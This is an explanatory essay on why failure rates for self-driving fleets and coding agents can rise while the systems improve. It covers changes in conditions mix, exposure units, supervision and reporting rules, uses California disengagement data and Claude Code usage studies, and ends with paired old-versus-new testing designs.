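# Reading AI safety trends when test and deployment conditions get harder

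## How a failure rate can rise while the system improves

People often judge AI systems by a failure rate, such as human takeovers per thousand miles for a self-driving car, corrections per session for a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs programs for its user), or successful attacks per hundred attempts in a safety test. Reading a change in that rate as progress or decline assumes that conditions stayed the same, and for AI systems they often don't. A company that improves its cars sends them into heavier traffic, and a programmer who has come to trust an agent gives it bigger jobs. The rate can then stay flat or rise even though the system has improved at every kind of task it does. Several methods for dealing with this problem come from demography and epidemiology, where it arises because human populations age.

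### The raw rate as a weighted average

An *event* is whatever the rate counts, such as a crash or an intervention. An *intervention* is any act by which a human supervisor stops, corrects or takes over from the system. *Exposure* is how much opportunity there was for events to occur, measured in miles, hours, tasks, turns or attempts. The *raw rate*, which demographers call the crude rate, is events divided by exposure, with no adjustment for conditions.

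Some exposure is harder than the rest. A *stratum* is a group of exposure with similar difficulty, such as city driving at night, and the *conditions mix* is the shares of exposure that fall in easier and harder conditions. Suppose stratum *i* has exposure nᵢ and eᵢ events, and total exposure is N. Then

raw rate = Σ eᵢ / N = Σ (nᵢ / N) × (eᵢ / nᵢ)

The raw rate is the sum, over all strata, of each stratum's share of exposure times its own rate. This holds however the exposure is divided. A raw rate can therefore change because the stratum rates changed or because the shares did. *The INDEPTH standard population for low- and middle-income countries, 2013* makes the same point about death rates, which depend on the rate at each age and the number of people of that age, so a direct comparison of two periods can show a spurious difference.

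To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a company runs a fleet of automated cars, each with a human supervisor, that drives a million miles a year. Rates are in interventions per 1,000 miles.

| | Year 1 miles | Year 1 interventions | Year 1 rate | Year 2 miles | Year 2 interventions | Year 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900,000 | 90 | 0.10 | 500,000 | 30 | 0.06 |
| Hard | 100,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 500,000 | 300 | 0.60 |
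| All | 1,000,000 | 190 | 0.19 | 1,000,000 | 330 | 0.33 |

Supervisors intervene 40% less often per easy mile in year 2, and 40% less often per hard mile. The raw rate nevertheless rises from 0.19 to 0.33, or by 74%. The identity shows where the rise comes from:

Year 1: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.19

Year 2: 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.33

In both years, a hard mile produced ten times as many interventions as an easy mile, and hard miles rose from a tenth of the driving to half. If the company had used the year-1 system on the year-2 roads, the raw rate would have been 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.55. The harder mix alone would have raised the rate by 0.36, but the improved system lowered it by 0.22.

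The same figures in reverse order describe a fleet that gets worse. Its raw rate falls by 42%, from 0.33 to 0.19, while its rate on each kind of road rises by two thirds. A falling raw rate therefore needs as much checking as a rising one.

### When a reversal can and cannot happen

Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses when the population is divided into subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) traces the name to a paper Simpson published in 1951, though Karl Pearson had described the pattern in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903. It gives an example from early Covid-19 data, where the death rate among cases was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group. This can only happen if the patients in the two countries differed in age.

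The raw failure rate is a weighted average of the stratum rates, so it cannot lie outside their range. If the highest stratum rate in the later period is below the lowest in the earlier period, no change of mix can produce a full reversal. A reversal is also impossible if the mix stays the same, because the same weights then apply to both sets of rates. But if the two ranges overlap, some pair of mixes will produce a reversal.

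The fleet's intervention rates overlap widely between the two years, running from 0.10 on easy roads to 1.00 on hard roads in year 1 and from 0.06 to 0.60 in year 2. The improved system on a hard road still needs six times as many interventions as the old system on an easy one. To rule out a rise in the raw rate under every possible mix of roads, the company would have had to cut the hard-road rate by more than 90%, to below 0.10. If hard miles make up a share h of year 2, the raw rate is 0.06 + 0.54h, which exceeds the year-1 raw rate of 0.19 once h is above about 24%.

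Below that point the distortion is smaller and probably easier to miss. With a hard share of 20%, the year-2 raw rate would be 0.168, so the raw rate would show a 12% improvement when the real one is 40%.

A country's overall death rate can stay flat or rise as its population ages, even when people of a given age become less likely to die. Silva, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal trends and regional disparities in mortality from acute myocardial infarction*, found that between 2015 and 2024 Brazil's death rate from heart attacks fell by 1.8% to 3.0% a year in every age group from 40 upward. The crude rate for the whole country showed no statistically significant change (−0.16% a year), because more Brazilians had reached the ages at which heart attacks are common. Dhungel, Wada and colleagues (2022), in *Time to update the Japanese standard population for comparing mortality rates*,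 report that Japan's crude death rate from all causes rose by 67% for men and 78% for women between 1980 and 2015. When they held the age structure fixed, the rates fell by 45% to 47% for men and 55% to 58% for women, depending on which year's population they used.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) in which full reversals had a probability of 3% or less in randomly generated tables. It adds that the practical value of this figure depends on whether the sampling assumptions are sensible. They are not sensible for AI systems, because people choose the conditions in which a system works and tend to choose harder ones when it improves.

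### Why harder conditions follow improvement

Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, calls this general tendency the "law of stretched systems". Under this law, every system runs at its capacity, and people use any improvement to do more, faster and in more complex ways. One example comes from a review of military equipment. Designers wanted the equipment to lighten operators' workload, but commanders used it to demand more of them. The "law" summarizes a recurring pattern in observational evidence and doesn't estimate how quickly difficulty catches up with ability.

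In automated driving, operators widen the *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours they intend the system for. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes cars that already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and a plan to extend the same validation approach to snow. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company began opening its driverless service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities. Snow is a clearer example of harder conditions than new cities, which are not necessarily more difficult to drive in.

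Users of AI agents widen the range of tasks the agents face. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, analysed 200,000 transcripts from February and August 2025 in which its own staff used Claude Code, its coding agent. It scored each task for complexity from 1 (basic edits) to 5 (weeks or months of expert work), and the average rose from 3.2 to 3.8. The share of use for building new features rose from 14% to 37%, and the share for design and planning rose from 1% to 10%. Many of the engineers described the boundary of what they would delegate as a "moving target". Over the same six months, the average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. If harder tasks need more human input, which seems likely, that fall understates how much the agent improved. Anthropic cautions that the change in task mix may partly reflect how teams adopted the tool.

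The drift continued among the wider public. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total, while writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. The estimated value of the average session, based on freelance prices, rose by 27%. It also rose within each of the main kinds of coding work, by about 32% for fixing and 43% for building. Price is only a rough proxy for difficulty. But if the two move together at all, fixing sessions were harder in April than in October, and an analyst who compared only fixing sessions would still mistake some of the change in conditions for a change in the system. Tasks with the same label can get harder over time, so grouping by label may not fully control for difficulty.

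Testers deliberately replace a test with a harder one when nearly every system passes it, because it no longer shows differences between the systems.

### Four causes of a changed rate

A rate can change because of

- the system,
- the conditions,
- the supervisors, or
- the reporting.

The identity separates conditions from everything else, but the other three are still mixed together inside each stratum rate. For interventions, a stratum rate is roughly a product of three factors:

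recorded interventions per mile = situations the system mishandles per mile × share of them in which the supervisor steps in × share of those that someone records

The intervention count also includes times when supervisors stepped in although nothing was wrong. Only the number of mishandled situations describes the system itself. In the fleet example, the table would have been exactly the same if the car had not improved and supervisors had stepped in 40% less often.

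Supervisors do differ by this much. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. The experienced users also let the agent act without step-by-step approval about twice as often. Anthropic takes this as a change in the style of oversight, with less checking beforehand and more stepping in midway. The consequence for a trend follows from the same identity, with groups of users as the strata. If new users account for three quarters of all turns, the overall interruption rate is 6%. If experienced users account for three quarters, it is 8%. That is a rise of a third with the same software. (The calculation treats the whole gap between 5% and 9% as a matter of supervision. Some of it may come from the tasks, since people also interrupt more on complex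 ones.)

Interruptions also aren't always a sign of failure. When Anthropic sorted the reasons, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. But in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements.

Another result in the study is harder to attribute to changes in supervision. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. Paying less attention would not be expected to make people succeed more often. But they may have become better at using the tool, and the figures cannot distinguish that from an improvement in the model. Anthropic acknowledges that a related measure, how long the agent works before it stops, shows only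 the net result of changes in the users, their tasks and the product.

Reporting can change a failure rate even when nothing changes on the road. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this happens in automated driving. Under the US federal crash-reporting order, companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash, and several reports may describe the same one. California's rules used to centre on disengagement reports, which record each time automated driving ended early during a test, but the state has changed them. A company with better sensors and logs may also record more events than a rival simply because it detects more of them.

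### Two questions

How much this matters depends on whether the reader wants to know how much harm occurs now or whether the system performs better than it used to under similar conditions.

The raw rate and the count behind it are the right measures of present harm, and adjusting them for difficulty would be a mistake. The fleet's supervisors had to step in 190 times in year 1 and 330 times in year 2. The company's choice to drive more hard miles explains the increase, but the extra interventions still happened. The 40% fall in the rate on each kind of road is the relevant figure for judging improvement. A change in the mix of conditions therefore makes the raw rate misleading only as a measure of improvement. A change in supervision or reporting can distort the measures of both harm and improvement, because the count no longer tracks failures consistently.

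Epidemiologists routinely separate underlying risk from the total burden of disease. *Divergent Cardiovascular Disease Burden in Hungary and Iraq* uses age-standardised rates to compare the underlying risk in the two countries, and crude rates to describe the load on their health systems. In Brazil, heart attacks killed 90,811 people in 2015 and 94,248 in 2024. Hospital planners need those counts, but judging whether the risk at a given age has fallen requires the age-adjusted rate, which Silva and colleagues found declined by 2.6% a year.

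Lin and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI. They argue that incident data can be good for monitoring and still not support a claim that one system performs better than another, because that claim also requires comparable exposure and conditions. Some decisions depend on a single stratum. A city deciding whether to admit the fleet to its difficult streets needs the hard-road rate of 0.60 and some idea of how human drivers do on the same streets. The 0.33 figure and the 40% improvement are of little use for that decision.

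## What to record, and how to tell when supervision or reporting has changed

An analyst can adjust a failure rate for difficulty only if someone recorded, while the system was running, how difficult each part of the exposure was. Lin and colleagues warn in their paper on compliance data that information about exposure and operating conditions may be impossible to recover after deployment if nobody collected it from the start.

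### Choosing the event, the exposure and the conditions

The record needs a definition of the event, a unit of exposure and a set of difficulty variables (conditions that make a failure more or less likely). The definition alone can greatly change a count. Waymo's driverless cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). California now requires companies to report "vehicle immobilizations", but a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. According to the overview, the cars eventually completed their trips, so most of the 1,593 stops would probably not have counted.

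Difficulty variables should describe the job before the system starts on it. For a car, these might be road type, speed limit, weather and time of day. For a coding agent, they might be the kind of task and the size of the codebase. The time an agent spends on a task is a poor choice, because a better agent may finish sooner and so make hard tasks look easy. (Even well-chosen labels contain errors, which a later section takes up.)

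The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains a usable list of changes to record for driving. A company testing without a driver must apply for a modified permit to add a type of road, raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, enter a new area, change its days or hours of operation, or lift a restriction on conditions. The applications also date each change.

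Investigators look closely at failures and hardly at all at uneventful driving, so a company may log conditions only when something goes wrong. Such a log gives each condition's share of the failures but not its failure rate. In the imaginary fleet from the previous section, the intervention rate on hard roads fell by 40% from year 1 to year 2. But because the company drove five times as many hard miles, hard roads' share of interventions rose from 53% (100 of 190) to 91% (300 of 330). An analyst with only the intervention counts would probably conclude that the cars had become worse on hard roads.

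In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) tested a research van on a 9.9 km suburban route, using software based on Autoware, an open-source driving system. The van covered 236 km in automated mode over 26 rides, with 30 disengagements, or early ends to automated driving. Because the team recorded speed and time for all of their driving, they could compare the van's speed at each disengagement with its speed overall. They found that disengagements were disproportionately common at low speeds.

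Their hourly figures show how much counts and rates can differ. The hour of the day with the most disengagements had nine in 99 minutes of driving, or 5.5 per hour. Another had only three, but in 17 minutes, or 10.6 per hour. With so few events, the differences between hours were not statistically significant, but someone using only the counts would have ranked these two hours in the wrong order.

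### How the unit of exposure can reverse a trend

Suppose a company moves its test cars from highways to city streets. The cars drive the same number of miles, but more slowly and on shorter trips.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |
| Hours | 2,000 | 5,000 | +150% |
| Trips | 5,000 | 25,000 | +400% |
| Interventions | 200 | 300 | +50% |
| Per 1,000 miles | 2.0 | 3.0 | +50% |
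| Per 100 hours | 10 | 6 | −40% |
| Per 100 trips | 4.0 | 1.2 | −70% |

The company could truthfully announce that interventions rose by half or that they fell by 70%. The rates are tied together by simple identities, such as

interventions per hour = interventions per mile × miles per hour

Here the rate per mile rose by a factor of 1.5 while average speed fell from 50 to 20 mph, or 0.4 of its old value, so the rate per hour fell to 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 of its old value. The two rates move in opposite directions whenever a change in speed more than cancels an opposite change in the rate per mile.

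No unit suits every purpose. A passenger may care most about the chance of trouble on a trip, while an engineer usually wants the unit closest to the opportunities for a particular failure. Seegert and colleagues report 0.127 disengagements per kilometre, 4.76 per hour and 1.15 per ride, but they also counted traffic lights. The van passed 312 of 316 lights (98.7%) without a disengagement. The four failures still amount to one every 59 km, or one every six or seven rides. On a route with twice as many lights per kilometre, the team should expect the same software to have twice as many traffic-light failures per kilometre and the same number per light.

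Rates for AI agents can be calculated over several units, including tasks, sessions, hours and turns, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Interventions per session can fall simply because people divide their work into shorter sessions. Storing the count of every plausible unit and plotting the trend in at least two of them takes little effort. If the trends diverge, the kind of work has changed, and the analyst should find out how before drawing conclusions about the system.

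### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing automated cars on its public roads to report their disengagements once a year. The reports gave the miles each company drove in automated mode and the circumstances of each disengagement, and journalists and analysts used them to calculate miles per disengagement.

According to the IoT M2M Council's *Autonomous vehicles may soon be safer than humans*, Waymo, then part of Google, recorded 341 disengagements in 424,000 miles in 2015, or 0.80 per 1,000 miles. In the 2025 reports it had 174 in about 3.35 million miles, or 0.05 per 1,000 miles, a 94% fall. Skokan and Mareček (2025), in *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?*, found that reported disengagements generally declined even as the distance driven grew. They consider better technology a possible explanation, but warn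 that differences in operational design domains and reporting practices limit any direct comparison.

The 94% fall is so large that some of it is very likely real, but it is hard to say how much, partly because the reports covered a changing portion of the driving. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the California DMV's announcement of the 2025 figures, lists what companies did not have to report: driving on private roads, in other states or in simulation, and disengagements in services running under deployment permits. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, by the California State Assembly's count, so its test miles were a small part of the total. Once a company's cars are good enough to carry the public in some area, their driving there can drop out of the reports. The reports then cover only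 the driving the company still wants to test, which could be harder or easier than before.

Supervision was changing too. Of the 9 million test miles in the latest reports, 4.2 million were driverless, with no test driver in the seat to take over. Total mileage had also roughly doubled from the previous year's figure, given in the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*.

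Companies could also interpret what counted as a disengagement. The Assembly's paper says the old definition covered deactivations of automated mode because the technology failed or because safety required the driver to take over immediately. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the decision to drop the reports, describes them as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". A company that used the narrow reading would have published a lower rate than one that used the broad reading, even with identical cars. Seegert and colleagues cite earlier studies of the California data that found anything from 0.0002 to 3 disengagements per mile. Differences in ability may explain much of that 15,000-fold range, but probably not all of it.

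The Robot Report notes that the numbers were self-reported and that most of the companies, including Waymo and Cruise, called the reports misleading. One founder quoted in Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* called them "woefully inadequate". Companies have an interest in discrediting a public ranking, but academic researchers had similar concerns. *Automated vehicles' safety* (Lee, Nguyen Long and Choi, 2025) found that disengagements also depended on human perceptions, the environment and the characteristics of the organisation running the test.

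The published rate's worst flaw was that a company could improve it by driving easy miles. In year 2, the imaginary fleet had 330 interventions in a million miles, or 0.33 per 1,000. If the company had driven another million miles on easy roads, at 0.06 interventions per 1,000, its total would have been 390 in two million miles. That would have cut its rate by 41%, to 0.195 per 1,000, without any improvement in the software. The company could also have lowered the rate by telling its supervisors to wait longer before taking over, which would have made the testing more dangerous.

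Nuro's figures illustrate this difficulty. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles* reports that Nuro had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025. Its average distance between disengagements fell from 2,044 miles to 646. The campaign group treats this as evidence that Nuro's technology is unproven, and compares Nuro's average with 19,234 miles for Waymo and 60,682 for Zoox.

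The rate per mile rose by a factor of 3.2. If a hard mile produces ten times as many disengagements as an easy one, as in the imaginary fleet, a shift from 10% hard miles to 56% would produce the whole increase without any change in the cars. Nuro may have made such a shift, its system may have become worse, or its test drivers may have become more cautious, and the totals are compatible with any of these explanations. Consumer Watchdog could fairly say that Nuro's cars still needed frequent intervention in testing, but not that they had deteriorated. The comparison with other companies is even weaker, and the DMV states that the reports were not designed for it.

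The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed the reports to identify the current limitations of automated driving. A description of what went wrong is more useful for that purpose than a rate.

### What California collects now

California adopted new rules on April 28, 2026 and stopped requiring disengagement reports. The California DMV said it dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Its *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the replacements, with monthly reporting starting August 26, 2026 and the first quarterly reports due by September 30.

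| Report | What counts | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Companies testing with a driver, and those selling cars that rely on a human to take over |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | All testing |
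| Collision | Any crash that the federal order covers | All permit holders |
| Mileage | Miles driven | All permit holders |

These changes clearly make trends easier to read. Routine takeovers no longer count, and the definition of hard braking does not depend on a driver's judgement. Companies must also report mileage for deployed cars.

Analysts still cannot calculate failure rates by type of road, because the California DMV requires companies to break down test miles only by vehicle and type of permit. Each system-failure report has to give the time, the cause, and the location to four decimal places of latitude and longitude, so anyone can look up the road and the weather. California will have little comparable information about the driving in which nothing failed.

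The hard-braking figures can also change because a fleet drives on different roads. Suppose a fleet brakes hard once every 1,000 miles on every kind of road, but the figures count only events on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. If it does 20% of its driving on those roads, it will report 0.2 events per 1,000 total miles. If that share grows to 60%, it will report 0.6, even though it brakes hard no more often than before. An analyst would need the mileage on the faster roads to correct for this.

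System-failure reports also require some judgement, since a company has to decide whether its driver took over because of a malfunction or only as a precaution. The distinction may be unclear when the software works as designed but makes a poor decision.

### Federal crash reports have no mileage

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. A crash is a more objective event than a disengagement because it usually depends less on what a supervisor thought might happen. But the federal data don't include exposure, such as miles driven, which is needed to calculate crash rates.

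The Assembly's paper counts 927 reported crashes in the twelve months before June 2026. Since 2021, companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. Without mileage, these figures cannot show which state had the highest crash rate, or whether the rate anywhere is rising. The ranking may just reflect where companies drive most. The 927 crashes could be better or worse than the year before, depending on how much the fleets grew.

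California's new rules partly fix this, because the state will receive crash reports and mileage from the same companies. Severe crashes will still be too rare for most annual comparisons. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to establish a statistical difference in severe crash rates. Comparing crash rates with those of human drivers raises further problems of exposure, which a later section covers.

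### Matching the record to the claim

Lin and colleagues use both sets of reports to describe four ways an accurate record can fail to support a conclusion. In a *construct mismatch*, the event does not represent the capability in question. In an *exposure mismatch*, the analyst has not defined the opportunities for failure. In a *domain mismatch*, the claim covers conditions other than those in which people used the system. A *capture and governance mismatch* comes from how the data were produced, including which events the company can detect, how it classifies them and who controls access to the logs.

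They propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions needed to infer the claim from the data. The evaluator starts with the claim and works back to the evidence it requires, instead of starting with whatever data are available, as is usual. The table below applies this to the claim that Nuro's system got worse between 2024 and 2025.

| Mismatch | What the evaluator must specify | The Nuro claim |
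|---|---|---|
| Construct | The capability, and why the event represents it | A takeover may reflect a cautious driver as well as a system failure |
| Exposure | The opportunities over which to measure performance | Nuro reported total miles for both years |
| Domain | The conditions that the claim covers | The totals do not show how the mix of roads, traffic and weather changed |
| Capture and governance | How the company detects, classifies and releases events, and how outsiders can check | Nuro reported its own disengagements |

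The claim meets the contract's requirement on exposure, at least in miles, but has gaps on every other item. The contract is a useful checklist, but it does not measure how large the error from each gap might be. Lin and colleagues say that their proposal is conceptual and offers no statistical estimator. They also note that the operator usually has both the best information about exposure and conditions and the most to gain from a favourable result, a conflict that no checklist removes. They suggest outside audits, independent replication and controlled access to the data.

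### Supervisors as part of the instrument

The number of interventions depends on the people supervising a system, and their habits change as they get used to it. DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* describes an analysis of the California reports for 2014 to 2019, in which disengagements initiated by the system decreased as automated miles accumulated, while those initiated by drivers rose slightly. Drivers may have trusted the technology less, or they may have learned its limits and stepped in sooner. Either could explain the rise without any change in the car, but they have opposite implications for the quality of the supervision.

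Anthropic's study of Claude Code shows the same ambiguity. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new ones (in 9% of turns against 5%), but they also used full automatic approval more often. Its use rose from about 20% of the time among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

The interruption rates compare people with different amounts of experience, not older and newer models, so the higher rate is no evidence that the model got worse. Selection probably also affects the rates, along with the differences in supervision and tasks already mentioned. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out in February 2026, so anyone with hundreds of sessions was a very heavy user. People who found the agent unhelpful had presumably stopped using it long before they reached that many sessions.

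Counting only interruptions also misses the corrections users make by rejecting a step. A new user who approves every step can reject a bad one before the agent takes it, but an experienced user who has turned on automatic approval can only correct the same mistake by interrupting. The interruption rate would therefore rise as users gained experience, even if the agent made as many mistakes as before and people caught as many of them. Counting rejected steps together with interruptions would remove most of this effect.

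We can learn even less about the model from the approval figures. They measure how much freedom users gave it, not whether that was wise. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so part of the increase may only reflect people finding the setting that changes this.

Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. This is better evidence of improvement, because success on the hardest tasks also rose. But the intervention figure is an average over sessions in general, while the success figure covers only the most difficult of four categories. Claude itself sorted the sessions into these categories and judged whether they had succeeded.

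The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session is real as a measure of how often a session needed human help, but the rate per turn could have risen if sessions got shorter. For example, if the average session had 60 turns in August and 30 in December (invented numbers), interventions would have risen from 9% of turns to 11%.

An agent can also stop to ask a question. Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If a new model asks more questions, its users may need to interrupt it less, and the lower count of interruptions would look like an improvement even if people spent just as much time helping. It is safer to record and report both kinds of stop separately.

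Supervision can vary with difficulty within a single period. In the study's data on Anthropic's wider business customers, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Suppose an agent mishandles 2% of easy actions and 4% of hard ones, and people can catch a mistake only where they are involved. The recorded rates would be at most 1.74% and 2.68%. At those rates, hard actions would appear about 1.5 times as error-prone as easy ones, when they are really twice as error-prone. If a customer moved to harder work, recorded mistakes would therefore rise less than actual mistakes.

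In the Autoware study, Seegert and colleagues reviewed the logs of all 30 disengagements and judged that six were unnecessary because the van had been driving safely and legally. In five of the six, the van was approaching an object it had detected, and the driver apparently did not trust it to respond. Excluding these six lowers the disengagement rate from 0.127 to 0.102 per kilometre. A second round of tests with more trusting drivers could therefore have produced an apparent 20% improvement with the same software.

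That 20% is rough because there were only 30 events, which gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 37%, and because an expert had to judge what the van would have done next. Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are subjective. They also left out two rides because they knew the object detection was not working. They disclosed this, and it is reasonable in a study of how the software normally performs, but a company that made such exclusions privately could considerably improve its reported rate.

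### Testing for a changed instrument

When the definition of an event changes, the most direct check is to reclassify old events under the new rules. Suppose a company recorded 1,000 events in a million miles under an old definition and 600 in a million miles under a new one, an apparent improvement of 40%. Reviewers draw 200 of the old events at random and find that 130 of them, or 65%, meet the new definition. The old count would then have been about 650 under the new rules, so the like-for-like improvement is only about 8%. Because the 65% comes from a sample, the true share could plausibly be anything from 58% to 71%. That range puts the true change between a 15% fall in events and a 3% rise, before allowing for chance variation in the counts.

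Reviewers' standards may drift, so they should classify a mixture of old and new events without knowing which are which. At least two people should classify each event so that the company can report how often they disagree. This is possible only if the company has kept the logs of events that did not qualify at the time. As long as it keeps those logs, it can safely use a narrow definition in what it publishes.

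To check whether supervision has changed, an analyst can replay each takeover in simulation, starting just before the human stepped in and letting the software continue. Suppose takeovers fall from 500 to 300 over the same roads and mileage, and replay shows that 300 of the earlier ones and 290 of the later ones were necessary. Total takeovers fell by 40%, but necessary ones fell by only 3%, so most of the drop came from supervisors making fewer unnecessary interventions.

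The accuracy of the result depends on how well the simulator predicts how other road users would have reacted. California's new rules require companies to report every system failure, regardless of the simulated outcome. That seems right for a public record, since a company could otherwise use its own simulator to remove inconvenient events. To show a trend, the company can publish the full count alongside the replay result.

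Replay also cannot find failures that the supervisor missed. To find those, someone has to review a random sample of uneventful exposure, such as driving with no takeover or code that the user accepted without comment. If one uneventful hour in 1,000 contains a missed failure, reviewers need to check about 3,000 hours for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

An easier check is to compare interventions with events that can be recorded without human judgement. For cars, these include collisions and braking harder than a fixed threshold. For coding agents, they might include failed automated tests or changes that someone later had to undo. The conditions should be the same in both periods, for example the same roads.

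| Interventions | Events that need no judgement | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | The system improved |
| Fall | No change | Supervisors step in less, or the company records less |
| Rise | No change | Supervisors are more cautious, or the company records more |
| Rise | Rise | The system got worse, or conditions got harder in a way the record misses |

The two kinds of event are not fully independent. A driver who takes over early prevents some hard braking and collisions, so more cautious supervision can raise the numbers in the first column and lower those in the second. Sensors and logging software also change, which can affect what gets recorded. The table is most useful for deciding what to investigate next.

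Supervisors may interrupt less because they have gained experience. To check this, the analyst can compare different people at the same stage, such as users in their tenth session in October and other users in their tenth session in January. Comparing the same people over time does not help, because they gain experience as the months pass. If the January group interrupts less on similar tasks, experience with the product is not the reason. The two groups may still differ in other ways, since people who adopt a tool early are often unlike those who adopt it later.

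Every trend should also list the dates of relevant changes, including software releases, reporting rules, default settings and supervisor training. If a trend jumps on the date of a rule change and there was no release near it, the rule change is probably the cause. Anthropic reasoned in a similar way about the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the top 0.1% of turns), which grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across several model releases. Anthropic argues that if better models were the only cause, the length would have jumped at each launch. It suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. The length then declined somewhat from mid-January, which Anthropic suggests may be because the user base doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects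 to more tightly defined work.

Dates help little when a company changes its software and its reporting in the same week, or when an authority replaces one measure with another and never collects both together. California's last announced disengagement figures run to November 2025, and companies began filing the new monthly reports in August 2026. The state does not seem to have published both measures for any month, so anyone who wants to join the two series will have to ask the companies to reclassify their old events.

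## Running old and new versions on the same cases

California could have joined its two series by having companies report both measures for a few months. Software often allows a stronger comparison, because a developer that has kept the old version can run it again. Both versions get the same cases, and the same graders judge the results by the same rules. A difference between their failure rates then can't come from a change in the mix of conditions, and is much less likely to come from changes in supervision or reporting.

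### Why pairing needs fewer cases

Suppose a developer gives the same 1,000 coding tasks to the old and new versions of an agent.

| | New version succeeds | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| Old version fails | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The old version fails 20% of the tasks and the new one 17%. On 930 tasks the two had the same result, so those tasks don't help to tell them apart. The evidence is in the other 70, of which only the new version completed 50 and only the old version completed 20. If the versions were equally good, the 70 should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 1,000 trials. (Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.)

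Let n be the number of tasks, b the number that only the old version fails and c the number that only the new version fails. Then

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error of the improvement is 0.83 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 4.6 points. If the developer had given each version its own random sample of 1,000 tasks and found the same rates of 20% and 17%, the interval would have run from −0.4 to 6.4 points, which includes zero. Separate samples are less precise because some tasks are hard for both versions, and one version may get more of them by chance. Matching the precision of the paired test would have taken about 4,400 tasks per version.

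Pairing saves less testing when the two versions tend to fail on different cases, which is common when failures are very rare, but both versions still face the same mix of conditions. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some of the 70 disagreements could be random. Running the old version twice shows how many disagreements arise with no change in the software.

### Bridging an old test and a new one

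If developers replace a *saturated* test (one that current systems pass almost entirely) and then compare the old version's score on the old test with the new version's score on the new test, they mix up two changes. In a *bridging design*, both versions take both tests. With invented failure rates, the results might look like this:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 8% | 50% |
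| New version | 2% | 30% |

The four cells show that the new version fails less often than the old version on both tests, by 75% on the old test and 40% on the new test. A developer that published only the current test at each release would report failure rates of 8% and then 30%, which looks like a serious decline in safety.

Analysts can't convert old scores to the new scale with a single multiplier, because moving to the new test multiplied the old version's failure rate by about six and the new version's by 15. If the developer can do only one extra run, it should usually be the old version on the new test, because the new test still has room to show differences. If the old version no longer runs, analysts have to link the tests statistically through shared items, which a later section explains.

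### Tests built from past failures

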